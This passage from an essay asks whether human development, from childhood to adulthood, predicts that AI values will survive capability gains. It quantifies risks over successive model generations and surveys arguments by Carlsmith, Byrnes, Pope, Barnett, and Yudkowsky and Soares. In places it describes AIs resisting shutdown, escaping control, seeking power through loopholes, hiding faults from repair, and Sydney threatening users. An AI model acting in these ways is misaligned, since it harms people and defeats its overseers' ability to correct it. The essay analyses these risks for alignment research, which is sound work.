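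There is no formula for values yet, as there is for the lift of a wing. One sceptical reader of Turner's essay had never seen a truly mechanistic explanation of anything in human psychology. Another suspected that people stay decent through a delicate balance of short-term rewards, which evolution adjusted over a very long time. If so, human decency may depend on details that would not carry over to an AI, just as flapping did not carry over from birds to aeroplanes.

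Pope's condition also applies to optimists, who can't conclude that the mechanism would still work at a much larger scale without knowing what it is. His reply is a good reason to study how children come to care about things, which is all Turner asks for. But it doesn't raise the chance that an AI built today, by people who haven't done that research, would keep its values. Aeroplane designers also learned from many crashes, whereas a serious failure with a superhuman AI might leave nobody able to try again.

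### Twenty small steps

Burget's argument for gradual progress avoids the large jump. The exam scores from GPT-2 to GPT-4 suggest a gain of just under 2 logits per generation, about as much as the average person gains between ages 10 and 25. Each generation could therefore be a smaller step than a child's whole growth into an adult.

Small risks add up over many generations, though. If an AI's values have a 99% chance of surviving each generation, and each generation's risk is independent, they have an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of surviving 20 generations. If the chance is 90% per generation, the chance of surviving all 20 falls to 12% (0.9²⁰). To have a 90% chance over all 20, developers would need about 99.5% per generation.

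Independence is a strong assumption, and dropping it can help or hurt.

| Assumption about the 20 steps | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 99% at each step, independent | 82% |
| 90% at each step, independent | 12% |
| One method throughout, equally likely to be 99% or 81% reliable | 42% |
| Reliability falls by a point a step, from 99% to 80% | 10% |
| 90% at each step, and each faulty model has a 50% chance of repair at the next step | 83% |
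| The same, but with a 5% chance of repair | 36% |

In the third row the average reliability is still 90%, but the developers don't know whether their method is good or poor. Successes tend to come together, which raises the overall chance of success. They are also evidence about the method. After five good steps, the chance that it is the reliable one has risen from 50% to 73%. That inference depends on later steps being like earlier ones. In the fourth row they aren't, so the first few successes would falsely reassure the developers.

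Repairs change the result more than anything else. In the fifth row, a sound model goes wrong 10% of the time and a faulty one returns to normal half the time. The share of sound models therefore settles at five in six, however many steps follow. Raising a child is more like this than like a chain that ends at the first failure, because parents expect lapses and deal with them. But the last two rows count only whether the twentieth model is sound. In 88% of cases at least one of the models goes wrong, so every fault has to be one that people survive and the model lets them fix. Once models can hide their faults, the chance of repair may fall towards the figure in the last row.

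The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, proposed a shorter chain in a talk in December 2025. He finds it plausible that alignment won't become radically harder over the next few "notches" of capability, and that models at that level could do much of the work of aligning their successors. Three steps that each have a 90% chance of success give a 73% chance overall, compared with 12% for the longer chain. Byrnes thinks this is circular. He accepts in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* that AI tools might make human alignment researchers perhaps 50% more productive. But he thinks a tenfold increase, or full replacement, would take AIs that already learn open-endedly by themselves, and researchers would need to align those AIs first.

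Carlsmith also separates two changes that people often lump together, meeting new situations and moving to a new level of intelligence, and thinks the first is much safer. Suppose the operators of a computer emulation of a particular person's brain got to know it well and then gave it an important job. They would be foolish to give it an intelligence-enhancing drug on the same day, because the mind they had tested would no longer be the one doing the job. Carlsmith wants developers to test a model at a fixed level of intelligence before they widen its options.

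In human life, new options and new abilities mostly arrive separately. People gain the right to vote and sign contracts at 18, but they don't become much cleverer overnight. From the mid-twenties on, they gain money and authority while their test scores stay level or fall. What we know about adults' values is therefore mainly evidence of how values respond to new options when ability stays fixed. It applies best to an AI whose developers expand its options and its abilities at different times.

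### Exactly right or good enough?

How much a mismatch matters also depends on how much of an AI's character has to survive. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that training will leave an AI with a tangle of strange drives, that the world it would like best would be worthless to people, and that a superintelligence would bring that world about. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), replies that this argument sets the standard for an AI that will rule the world. Even a small flaw in such an AI's values might be disastrous. Carlsmith would rather have developers build AIs that follow instructions safely, and he thinks larger flaws would be tolerable in those.

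On this view, the AI must keep refusing to resist shutdown, escape its developers' control or seize power. It should refuse because of what the action is, as an honest person refuses to tell a lie now even if that will lead them to tell five later. Its reasons needn't match a human's exactly. Carlsmith imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", which agrees with honesty throughout training but differs from it in a few odd cases. The AI might still be safe if none of those cases led to disaster. Similarly, image-recognition programs recognise ordinary cats in new pictures well enough to be useful, even though someone can doctor a picture of a gorilla so that a program labels it a school bus.

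The persistence version is easier to defend from human experience because it concludes only that a few firm refusals will last, not that a whole set of values will. People's tastes, ambitions and politics change a good deal between 20 and 50, but hardly anyone who would refuse to kill for money at 20 would agree to it at 50.

The size of the gain still matters, however, because a more capable AI searches harder for unusual options. One member of Carlsmith's audience pointed out that two people who agree about every ordinary choice would start to disagree if they looked hard enough for strange ones. Similarly, an AI that has a long-term goal and won't lie may find a way to gain power without lying, and each further prohibition leaves other routes open. Carlsmith counts this among the biggest problems for his approach, though he thinks it is less severe while an AI has few routes to power.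 He also calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with alien drives to turn down power, so he and Yudkowsky and Soares disagree mostly about how certain the disaster is.

### What can happen and what usually happens

In 1972 the flight attendant Vesna Vulović survived a fall of about 10 kilometres when her aircraft broke up. Her case proves that a person can survive such a fall, but it gives nobody a reason to expect to survive one. A single good example is enough to show that something is possible, whereas forecasting it requires knowing how often it happens in similar cases.

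Growing up shows that at least some values can survive a large gain in capability. The encyclopedia entry allows this modest use of analogy, since many good analogies show only that an idea deserves investigation, not how probable it is. Byrnes reasons this way in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, arguing that if people can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like AIs probably can too. He adds that nobody knows what code would give an AI human-like motives. Forecasting that a particular AI's values will survive because values usually do would require the missing link or a good record of similar cases.

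The researcher Matthew Barnett accuses his colleagues of sliding from one to the other. In *Against most AI risk analogies* (2024), he lists comparisons of AI to aliens, octopuses, engineered viruses and the sorcerer's apprentice. He thinks they give an impression of a detailed model of AI where none exists. People also choose them for effect. Cotra had compared training an AI to raising a baby chimpanzee that might tear off its owner's face as an adult, and Barnett asks why a golden retriever wouldn't have done equally well. The chimpanzee shows that a well-raised creature can turn dangerous, but not that an AI probably will. (The retriever has a weakness of its own, since it never becomes cleverer than its owner.)

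Barnett's complaint applies equally to anyone who pictures a kind child and ignores the cruel ones. Carlsmith notices that people use evidence about AI in the same selective way. Many were alarmed in 2023 when Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, threatened users, but they weren't reassured when later chatbots didn't.

Barnett would replace analogies with detailed arguments about AI itself. He expects AIs to grow up inside human society, with people shaping and inspecting them throughout. He doesn't present this as an argument, but he calls it a straightforward extrapolation of current trends. One reader answered that such an extrapolation relies on intuition as much as an analogy does, only less openly, and called it "reasoning by analogy with extra steps". The reader has a point about systems that don't exist yet, but for existing systems, experiments on models are better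 evidence than analogy or extrapolation.

Critics who reject childhood as a guide often turn to human evolution, but that comparison has mismatches too. Pope mocks it by imagining a car company run by insane space clowns who use landmines as hubcaps. The cars explode, but other manufacturers learn nothing about car safety because none of them would use landmines. Pope thinks the causes of humanity's break with evolution are also specific to evolution.

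Carlsmith adds that natural selection couldn't have made our ancestors want genetic fitness itself, because they had no concept of it, whereas a language model learns concepts such as honesty early in its training. Natural selection also involved no advance testing, whereas a developer in its place could have offered early humans contraceptives and watched what they did.

Evolution can still serve as an existence proof, as Byrnes uses it, that a process can select for one thing and produce minds that want another. This is compatible with childhood, which shows that values can last through a large gain in capability. To find out how often either happens in AI, researchers would have to measure the values of many systems before and after such a gain, and they have barely begun.
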